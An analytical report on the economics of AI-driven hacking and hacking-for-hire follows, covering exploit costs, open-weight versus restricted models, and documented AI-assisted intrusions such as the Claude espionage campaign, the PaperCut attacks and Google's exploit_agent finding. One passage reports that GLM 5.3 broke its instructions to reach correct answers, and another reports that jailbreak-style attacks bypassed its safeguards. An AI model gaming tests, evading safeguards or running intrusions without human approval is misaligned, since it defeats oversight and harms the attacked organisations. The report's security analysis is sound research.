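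Failed attempts are also included in the cost of the "$20,000 bug" that some people say Claude Mythos Preview found in the operating system OpenBSD. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that just under $20,000 paid for a thousand runs, which also found several dozen other flaws. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most $417 to $833. The run that found the famous flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

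Pesoli and colleagues also estimate the cost of human checking. In an earlier project, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. If an expert spent half an hour to two hours on each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. They put computing at $227 to $909 per accepted flaw, again as an illustration. Defenders have to pay for this checking, whereas attackers can leave most of it to automatic tests.

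Costs also depend on the software around the model. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), Lu and Chen gave three agents the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the same ten tasks. One agent succeeded on all ten for $8.58, or 86 cents per success. Another succeeded on five for $49.34, or nearly $10 per success. Each agent tried each task only once. The researchers also told the agents where outside data entered the program, so these are not the costs of an open-ended search. But the elevenfold gap suggests that sellers of automated hacking wouldn't be interchangeable, because a seller with better software could charge less or make more profit.

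### An attack that pays for itself

Smart contracts are the closest thing to a test of the whole formula, because a successful exploit delivers the money directly. In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on copies of 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. Each run cost $1.22 on average. The agent found two exploitable flaws, so its success rate was about 0.07% and each success cost $1,738.

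The two exploits brought in an average of $1,847 each in simulated money, for an average profit of $109. Xiao and colleagues present this as proof that autonomous attacks can be profitable. But the margin was very thin, and it excludes the researchers' own time. A few hours of a specialist's pay would have used up the total profit of $218. One exploit brought in only about $1,200, less than the average cost of finding a flaw.

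The profit would probably be larger now. Over four generations of Claude models, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit had already fallen by 70%, and an attacker could also save money by skipping unpromising contracts.

Those profits may be limited because other people can find the same flaws, as happened with both real contracts. A thief independently exploited one contract four days after the agent found its flaw, and took about $1,000. Somebody else found the flaw in the other contract and returned the money to its owners. If searching becomes cheap for everyone, more people will compete for the same money, which would reduce what each attacker earns and what each seller can charge.

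### Why most possible attacks never happen

Security researchers have long known that people carry out only a small share of the attacks that would work. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, attribute this to low average returns. An attacker who knows the name of somebody's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts that opened were worth.

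Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. Sending a fraudulent email to two million people costs little more than sending it to one million. An attack that needs work on each victim costs about twice as much for twice as many victims, so the attacker has to choose them well. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed to break even. The attacker needs some visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Even after decades of development, mammograms are only about 14.5 times as likely to flag a woman who has cancer as one who doesn't.

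Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so an attacker who needs an above-average return will ignore almost everyone. Cheap agents would make it much easier to pick out profitable victims. If each attempt cost a hundredth as much, the attacker would break even with one success in 2,000, and could choose targets using a sign only five times as common among profitable victims as among other people. Herley's reasoning is therefore compatible with a large rise in attacks on ordinary people. It does count against the first premise, that a shortage of skilled labour holds attackers back, because even a free expert would gain nothing from victims who have little worth stealing.

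A person whose mailbox is worth nothing to a thief can still be the target of a hired hacker. The client chooses the victim, and may want the mailbox because of a divorce or a lawsuit.

### Getting paid

Herley also argues that turning access into money is much harder than newspapers suggest. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so thieves need money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to fail. Herley concludes that the difficulty of recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, limits this business. That would explain why stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the account balances.

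Ransomware gangs can avoid banks because victims can pay in cryptocurrency. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites an estimate that victims paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. It also models a hypothetical ten-person gang that attacks 200 organisations a year, succeeds against 6.4% of them and collects an average of $165,000 from each success, for a total of about $2.1 million. After the gang pays roughly 20% to the ransomware's operator and covers its other costs, each member might keep $150,000.

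On these assumptions, an attempt brings in about $10,600 on average, counting the failures. If the gang could hire its ten members at $30,000 a year each, the model's figure for a Russian security professional, labour would cost $1,500 per attempt, so replacing all of them would save only about a seventh of the income. The gang would gain much more by using agents to attack 2,000 organisations instead of 200, but only if the extra targets were as easy to break into and as willing to pay.

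Software can also do some of the work after a break-in. Hilt and McArdle, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, built a demonstration system that sorts stolen company records, picks out valuable victims and drafts extortion letters to their executives. They say sorting such records by hand used to take weeks. An agent might also negotiate by email. It would help less with finding people to launder money or persuading a victim that a thief will delete stolen files as promised.

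### Trust, competition and cheaper methods

Price competition also requires buyers to know what they are buying. Most of the services that Mirian and colleagues tried to hire were useless. AI could make more of them competent, but it could equally help frauds write convincing advertisements and fake evidence of a break-in. Buyers who can't tell competent sellers from frauds will probably stay with sellers recommended by somebody they trust, and those sellers can charge more than the cost of computing.

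A lower price may also attract fewer new customers than the argument assumes. In that experiment a break-in already cost a few hundred dollars, yet the services that succeeded had targeted only a few hundred accounts in seven months. More people might buy if the service worked more often or carried less risk of arrest, but cheaper computing does not guarantee either.

Those services already used automatic tools, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes automation as a core skill of cybercriminals long before generative AI. New agents therefore have to compete with methods that are already cheap. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's figures for 2025, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 22% with misused login details. An attacker who can buy a working password has no reason to pay for an exploit, even if exploits have become much cheaper.

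This may explain why Lbath and colleagues reported no noticeable change in the delay before known attacks, even though the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. If a shortage of flaws had been holding attackers back, attacks would probably have come sooner. Public records may miss some of the change, since they include only attacks that somebody has noticed.

Cheap discovery may not lower prices much at the expensive end of the market. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for ways to take over an iPhone. Pesoli and colleagues say that buyers pay such prices for a reliable attack that few other people have. They expect unproven reports of flaws to become very cheap while dependable exploits stay expensive. Exclusivity supports their view, because a buyer who wants a secret exploit can't accept one that every seller has. Their view is weaker on reliability,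 since Mythos Preview has already built an exploit for Chrome's V8 that worked almost every time.

### What agents can practise in advance

The second premise, that agents can do the work, holds better for some jobs than others. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan argued in January 2026 that the number of tokens a group can afford will soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs. Heelan had agents write exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents produced more than 40 exploits and solved most of the tasks in under an hour. A run with Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

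Heelan thinks a job can be industrialised in this way if an agent has somewhere to try out ideas and a quick, accurate way to check the result. Exploit writing meets both conditions, because the agent can test its exploits on its own copy of the program.

During a break-in to a live network, one wrong move can get the agent thrown out. Heelan suggested watching whether companies succeed in selling agents that run other firms' computer systems without supervision, since those agents also have to avoid mistakes they can't undo. OpenAI's agents have since completed a long intrusion at Hugging Face without human direction, though not cheaply.

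### Whether slow adoption can last

People who accept these objections may still think the objections only delay the outcome. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. If prices keep falling like that, attacks that lose money because of their computing costs will eventually become profitable. This argument works for attacks such as searching stolen email, where computing is most of the cost, but it is much weaker for attacks whose main cost is paying money mules.

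Hilt and McArdle expect the change to come suddenly. They argue that criminals keep using familiar methods while those methods pay, then switch together when returns fall and a leading group proves that something else works better. They call this a "nexus event" and give cryptocurrency's effect on ransomware as an example. They think a switch to AI agents is close, because better defences have made ransomware less successful.

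The comparison with cryptocurrency shows how quickly crime can grow when one obstacle disappears. But cryptocurrency removed the obstacle of getting paid, whereas agents mostly reduce the labour of breaking in. The prediction is also hard to test, because criminals would make little use of agents now whether or not a sudden switch to them was coming. Trend Micro sells defences against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger, though its researchers may still be right.

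### Three different outcomes

People often use "commoditisation" for three changes that need different conditions.

The least demanding version of the argument is that existing criminals get cheaper tools. A ransomware affiliate who already knows how to choose victims and collect payment could use an agent to find a way in or sort stolen files. The agent wouldn't have to complete a whole intrusion, and the affiliate could correct its mistakes. This could cause a lot of harm even without new sellers or customers, because the same people would make more attempts.

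Automation could also lead more people to become criminals, but only if agents replace the knowledge that beginners lack, including how to avoid arrest and how to get paid. An agent that makes an expert ten times faster may still be useless to somebody who can't tell when it has made a mistake. New criminals would also compete with established gangs for the same victims, so the number of criminals could grow faster than the total amount they steal.

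A service in which the client only names a target and pays is the hardest to achieve. Its agents would have to succeed often against targets chosen by clients, and its owner would need a way to win clients' trust and collect fees without being caught. Such a service also depends on the seller being able to do things the client can't. Hilt and McArdle expect agents to replace much of today's trade in criminal services, because a criminal with an agent would no longer need to buy malware from one seller and stolen data from another. If agents became easy enough for anyone to use, clients could run one themselves and save the fee. Some clients would still pay a stranger to take the legal risk, as companies and law firms have paid private investigators.

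## Who can get capable systems, and how much skill they need

A client who wants to replace a hired hacker with an AI agent, or a criminal who wants to automate break-ins, needs access to a capable agent and the skill to use it. A model's developer largely decides who can get the model by choosing how to release it.

| Route | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
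| Restricted programme | Organisations that the developer has approved | Set conditions, monitor use, end access |
| Public service | Anyone who signs up, sometimes after an identity check | Refuse requests, monitor use, ban users, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Very little, because copies are already in other people's hands |

Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, but only approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes them as one model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable 5.1 declines high-risk security requests or passes them to another Claude model, so approved organisations get the same underlying skill with fewer refusals.

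### Restricted programmes and identity checks

Cheng and colleagues explain that one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Mythos Preview was its skill at building exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned the flaws it found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits.

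The restricted programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic funded their use of the model with $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Access is by invitation only. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations, which must each meet security requirements.

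That makes about 200 organisations. The three volunteers who maintain the library program are unlikely to be among them. They could still benefit if Anthropic or one of its partners scanned their code and reported the flaws, but somebody else would decide whether the program was worth scanning.

OpenAI offers a separate model for security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In June OpenAI made it more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and it beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Both companies require organisations to register before using the models best at building exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

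Companies check who is asking because they can rarely tell from a request what the person intends. A librarian might ask an agent to attack a copy of the library program before installing it, and a criminal could make the same request. Lbath and colleagues found that identity checks are in use but found no measurement of their effect on misuse, so nobody outside the companies can tell how well they work. The checks probably deter casual users more than organised criminals, since people misuse commercial services through stolen accounts and resold access.

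### The government's intervention in June 2026

Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. PulseAugur's *US restricts Anthropic's 'Mythos-class' AI, Zhipu AI releases open-weight GLM-5.2* attributes the action to national security concerns and reports that users lost access without warning.

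OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary arrangement in which the government could examine the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

Within days of the withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM 5.2. PulseAugur claims that the US order prompted the release. The order may have affected the timing, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June. Such an order can remove a model from a company's service but not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

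### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. If an open-weight model released in June performs as well as the best closed model of February, it is four months behind. Estimates of the gap in security skills range from about four to eight months. The table includes Epoch AI's estimate, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

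| Source of the estimate | Comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reported by Lbath and colleagues | GLM 5.3 with leading US models | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM 5.2 on short security tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM 5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM 5.3 on an index of security benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| Lbath and colleagues | The best open and closed models since 2024, on twelve benchmarks | About 8 |

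Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. AISI found that GLM 5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro and had not been among the strongest models.

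AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stops because it lacks the skill for one step or loses track of a long plan. But hacking for hire requires whole intrusions, so the longer gap is probably more relevant.

The estimates also cover different periods. The eight-month figure is an average over almost three years, and AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The plausible range for the eight-month figure is 5.4 to 10 months, which overlaps with the estimates from AISI and Epoch AI.

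Neither explanation accounts for the different estimates for GLM 5.3, which must come from the tests or from how the researchers combined them. Epoch AI built its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had also trained GLM 5.3 on practice tasks specifically to find flaws. Such training may improve a model's results on similar tests more than its other skills.

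A single figure for how far open-weight models lag hides large differences between them, and the lag in general ability also differs from the lag in security skills. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* finds that the model matches a closed model from February 2026 in security skills but one from December 2025 in overall ability. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on general tests and another open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind.

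The newest security result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The result puts open models about five months behind closed ones, and AISI concludes that this gap has broadly held. The danger has still grown, because closed models improved sharply in the spring and a model anyone can download has now caught up with that improvement.

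Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek made much less progress. On tasks that DeepSeek and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. An attacker could save a lot of money by using the cheap model for routine work and an expensive one for the difficult steps.

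### GLM 5.3 against Mythos Preview

Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August 2026, at first giving access only to selected security partners and holding the weights back for about two weeks. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Those protections work only when Z.ai runs the model, so they don't cover copies on other people's computers.

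In September, Anthropic compared the new GLM 5.3 model with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM 5.3 is also strong at building complete exploits by itself. Each model made 410 attempts, which would be ten for each of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench. GLM 5.3 succeeded 50 times (about 12%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (about 14%), according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026).

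A difference of six successes is too small to rank the models. If the attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with GLM 5.3 being between about six percentage points worse and three points better. The actual uncertainty is larger, because a model that fails on a flaw once will often fail on it again.

The comparison covers only one part of an attack. ExploitBench supplies the flaw, so a high score does not mean that the model could have found it. A high score also does not show that GLM 5.3 could match Mythos Preview at moving through a network, avoiding detection or deceiving an employee. By the time Anthropic published the comparison, Mythos Preview was more than five months old and Anthropic had stronger models.

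Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in portraying its rival's release as careless. Fasano and colleagues also report that simulated attackers got past GLM 5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. But the finding about raw skill is unflattering to Anthropic, because it means anyone could download a model about as good at this task as the one Anthropic was withholding.

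Other tests support part of the result. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that the exploits GLM 5.3 built for six Firefox releases in Epoch AI's test cost roughly $1,000 each. They needed only one click from the victim, so they were closer to usable attacks than exploits for an isolated component. The security company Irregular found that GLM 5.3 could also complete some multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate tests the model broke its instructions to reach correct answers. A test that checks only the final answer could therefore overstate its skill.

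### Whether a few months are worth having

Anthropic argues that restricting access gives defenders a head start. Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws before GLM 5.3 appeared, and criminals could not use Mythos Preview to look for the same ones. If each new closed model also goes to defenders first, they will always have better tools than people who have to wait for open weights.

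Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting access delays the spread of these skills "by months only", and that defenders should assume attackers already have them. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview reached its first partners. Patches can take longer than that to reach nearly all company machines, so a flaw found and fixed on the first day of that head start could still be open on many machines at the end. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November still had no known patch.

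The delay is therefore most useful to organisations that can repair their own software and deliver updates quickly. A browser maker that finds a flaw in May can protect most users by August. Four months may not be enough for the library program, whose users update slowly. Restricting the model could leave such projects worse off if its partners find flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, though attackers might have found some of those flaws anyway.

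Restriction also probably did more to slow the spread of exploit building than of flaw finding in the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios pointed out that in June researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos-class models. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that just over two months after the announcement, GLM 5.2 performed roughly as well as Mythos on targeted tests of finding flaws. But CAISI and AISI both rated GLM 5.2's overall security skills closer to those of Opus 4.6, which could rarely build an exploit in Anthropic's Firefox test.

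The writer Nathan Lambert initially doubted that the release of GLM 5.3 had done much harm. On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, he noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But the lack of public attributions is weak evidence that the release did little harm, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on private computers.

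By the end of the month, PHP2Shell and other serious flaws had become public. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, wrote that the risks "started to materialize" with these disclosures. The disclosures are good evidence that people are finding dangerous flaws faster, but much weaker evidence against open weights in particular, since OpenAI's researchers were among those who found the PHP flaws.

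### What a beginner can do

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter at the news site CyberScoop, who had no coding experience, spent six hours trying to find a flaw with two free AI models. One of them, Gemini Flash 3.8, suggested looking for software that was popular but less heavily examined than an operating system. Otto chose an add-on for WordPress, a program for running websites. More than 40,000 sites had installed the add-on.

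Otto followed the models' directions without knowing many of the terms. This process uncovered a flaw that could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to a site. Otto reported it to a security company, which confirmed it within 24 hours. The flaw now has a CVE number.

Otto concludes that for many kinds of bug "the barrier for discovery has disappeared". The experiment shows that somebody who can't program can find a real flaw in software that people use. But it was a single attempt, and a reporter who had found nothing would have had less reason to write about it. Otto also covers security for a living, which helped in choosing what software to examine and where to send a report. A controlled trial would randomly assign beginners to work with or without AI on the same programs, then count each group's real flaws and false reports.

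The flaw was also fairly easy to find, much easier than building a browser exploit. Otto did not attack anyone's website. A criminal would still have needed to find a site with the add-on, trick its administrator and make use of the result.

CVE records offer broader but less direct evidence. Most of the credits in 2026 went to people or teams with no earlier credits. Some may be beginners like Otto, while others may be experienced programmers who had never looked for flaws before.

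Security companies disagree about how much skill an attacker still needs. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Crystal Morin of Sysdig says that a person with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially repeat a largely automated attack that Sysdig had studied. Aaron Walton of Expel says that criminals still prefer Claude and ChatGPT because open-weight models require considerable expertise and computing power. Researchers also told Axios that many early AI-assisted attackers made basic mistakes, such as leaving their own servers exposed.

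The size of GLM 5.2 supports Walton's point about computing power. The model has 744 billion parameters, so even a version compressed to half a byte per parameter would need about 370 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. A beginner can rent time on a hosting company's copy instead, but that company may monitor its customers or hand its records to investigators. Running a large model privately takes money or technical knowledge, which established criminal groups are more likely to have than a client with a grudge.

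## Documented attacks in which AI did much of the work

Criminals and government hackers have used AI agents in real attacks since at least the summer of 2025. In the earliest public cases a person directed the agent. In November 2026 Google reported finding a system that went from a new patch to an attack without anyone approving the steps.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get into networks and collected passwords. It then analysed the stolen files to estimate how much each victim might pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000, though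 victims may have paid less or nothing.

The criminal ran the campaign, so it is weak evidence that AI can carry out attacks autonomously. It is better evidence that an agent can help after a break-in by reading the stolen records and deciding what they are worth. Anthropic thought such a campaign would otherwise have needed a team.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a more automated campaign, which it had detected in September and blamed on a group sponsored by the Chinese government. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

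Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the software around the model and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in a campaign, for example to approve the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them. The percentage is hard to interpret because approving an attack takes seconds, while scanning a network takes thousands of small operations, so people could do a tiny share of the work and still make every important decision. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

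Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone else to confirm its account. Anthropic's records of what the attackers asked Claude to do and how Claude responded are strong evidence about the model's part in the attack, but outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of them.

### A zero-day that criminals probably made with AI

Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes regular reports on how attackers use AI. In February 2026 it wrote that attackers were only "beginning to show interest" in building agents to help develop malware and other tools.

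Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, describes several prominent criminals who were planning together to attack many systems at once. They had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source program for managing computers over the web. The exploit let them skip two-factor authentication, though they still needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the program's makers and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began, so there are no known victims.

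Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit contained long, textbook-style explanations and an apparently made-up severity score. Criminals have little reason to explain a private tool to beginners, so these are good signs that a model wrote it. They are weaker signs that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a kind that language models are good at spotting, but human researchers find such mistakes too.

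Google wrote that it believed the criminals had used AI. Four months later, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) made the stronger claim that this was the first confirmed case of criminals building a working zero-day exploit with AI.

The May report also covers government hackers. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits, work that Google thinks would be impractical without AI. Another group, with suspected links to China, used agents to search for flaws at a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google describes automated searching and testing in the second case but does not report a completed break-in.

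### Thousands of passwords in under six hours

Google's September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a case investigated by Mandiant, Google's security company. An attacker, probably seeking money, used a programming chatbot and a set of written instructions to assemble a group of agents inside an organisation's cloud systems. The agents scanned for targets, collected thousands of login credentials and dealt with errors themselves. The campaign took less than six hours, and ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that this included planning and building it.

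News accounts differ on how the attack began. ITPro reports that the agents also carried out the first break-in, while SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker got into the cloud systems before assembling the agents. If SiliconANGLE is right, the case is evidence of what an intruder can do with agents once inside, but not of whether agents can break in.

Thousands of stolen credentials may represent fewer victims, because one organisation can lose many passwords at once and some of them may no longer work. Those that do work are valuable to other criminals.

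Some attackers don't pay for their computing, so falling prices make little difference to them. In April, one used a leaked access key to run powerful processors at a victim's expense. Google also suspects that a group linked to China ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor the requests.

Google said in September that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous system for an entire attack on real targets. Its report covered April to June, so it left out a large campaign that began on August 31.

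### The PaperCut attacks

The Australian company PaperCut makes software that manages printers for schools, businesses and other organisations. In late August 2026, attackers were combining two unknown flaws in the software, and the company issued emergency patches on 27 August, according to SC Media. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure.

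On 31 August another attacker started working on the same flaws, which were by then n-days. The security company GreyNoise found that this attacker began with an empty workspace and took control of a victim's server just under four hours later. Two hours after that, the attacker first gained administrator control of a victim's whole network. AI developed and tested the exploits on private copies of PaperCut before hundreds of agents attacked real servers. SC Media reports that the agents used a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's programming software.

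*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) counts organisations, while *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) counts servers. The totals differ because an organisation can run more than one server and GreyNoise could not match every victim to a named organisation. Of the 440 servers, 204 belonged to the education sector.

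GreyNoise saw the attacker gain administrator control of the whole network at only 12 of the 395 organisations, or about 3%. At one of them, an American high school, the attacker did this within seven minutes of first gaining access.

Once the full campaign started, it compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. That speed is weak evidence about AI, because any program that repeats a working exploit against a list of servers can be very fast. In 2003 the Slammer worm, which contained no AI, infected tens of thousands of computers within about ten minutes. The four hours of preparation are much better evidence of a change, because many n-days used to take specialists a month or more to exploit. However, this attacker started with patches and four days of public discussion to learn from.

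Blackpoint Cyber, a second security company, studied the same attacker from files left in an exposed folder. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes records of the AI comparing old and new versions of the software, building an attack tool and running it against larger and larger groups of targets. The records also include the user interrupting the work, so a person was supervising at least part of the campaign.

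The attacker tried to avoid attacking organisations in 28 countries but failed in some cases. A criminal who accepts any victim can tolerate such mistakes, but a hired hacker whose AI agents break into the wrong company could alert investigators and lose the client.

### Ransomware and campaigns that cost a few dollars

Ransomware groups have started to use agents too. In the JadePuffer case, which became public in July 2026, AI did much of the attacker's work. In September another ransomware operator was reported to have spent about $4 per company. In October an attacker reportedly breached more than 100 company websites for about $50, or less than 50 cents each.

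These amounts are far below what AI companies and researchers have spent on difficult exploits. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits, for example, cost about $2,000 each. The cheap campaigns most likely attacked easier targets or reused one method, since the cost of developing an exploit is tiny when divided among a hundred victims.

The figures almost certainly leave out the attacker's own time. Somebody had to set up the agents and turn the results into money. Pesoli and colleagues priced expert work at $100 to $250 an hour, so $50 would buy half an hour at most.

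It also matters whether $4 is the cost of attacking a company or of breaking into one. If $4 is the cost per attempt and 3% of attempts led to control of the whole network, each success would cost about $130. The 3% comes from the PaperCut campaign and counts only organisations that the attacker had already entered, so the $130 is only illustrative. Even so, it is well below the $1,000 median price that KELA found for access to a company network in 2021. Brokers who sell such access could therefore profit much more or charge much less if easy targets remained plentiful.

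### From a patch to an attack without approval

Google's November *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes an automated system called exploit_agent, which Google found on a server its operator had left open to the internet. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the system compares versions of popular web applications from before and after a patch to look for the flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it. It could use several AI models, some supplied by companies and others run locally.

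People built the system and gave it access to the models. Comments in its settings were in Russian, and one described it as a "pilot". The victims' data suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first attacker Google had found using language models to automate the whole attack, including unauthorised access to organisations. It ran without the human approval of important steps that was part of the 2025 espionage campaign, in which Claude carried out much of the attack.

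Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful and described a system set up to reach "an attempted break-in" by itself. The server contained data stolen from victims, but it also held ordinary tools for guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. Some of the data could have come from attacks that used those tools. Costello's wording is safer unless investigators can say how many break-ins exploit_agent completed.

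The discovery still matters because it shows an attacker using AI to turn a patch into an exploit, which Anthropic's researchers had tested in a laboratory. Riley reports that Google thinks such attackers may prefer n-days to zero-days because a patch gives the model a limited amount of code to search.

Other attackers used free AI agent programs designed for authorised security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used one such program, ARTEX, against banks, government bodies, hospitals and other organisations since at least August. Google saw an intruder use a similar program in an attack on the US aerospace sector. These programs currently "trade stealth for velocity", as Google puts it, and leave traces that make them easier to detect. Being detected is a bigger problem for a hired hacker than for a criminal attacking hundreds of companies.

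Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI helping attackers, but the figure covers only one month and does not separate exploits made with AI from the rest. Markovic reports that defenders are also dealing with many AI-written exploits that are claimed to work but don't.

### Whether anyone hired the attackers

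The table compares six of the cases. The last column gives any public sign that the attacker was working for somebody else.

| Case | Reported by | Targets or victims | Main evidence of AI use | Sign of a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | Anthropic | At least 17 organisations | Anthropic's records of Claude | None; the attacker demanded ransoms |
| Espionage, November 2025 | Anthropic | About 30 targets, a few breached | Anthropic's records of Claude | A government sponsor, according to Anthropic |
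| Criminal zero-day, May 2026 | Google | No known victims | The style of the exploit | None |
| Credential theft, September 2026 | Google | Thousands of credentials | Mandiant's investigation of the break-in | None; probably for profit |
| PaperCut, September 2026 | GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber | 395 organisations | The attacker's activity and files | None |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Google | Mostly French websites | Files on the attacker's server | None |

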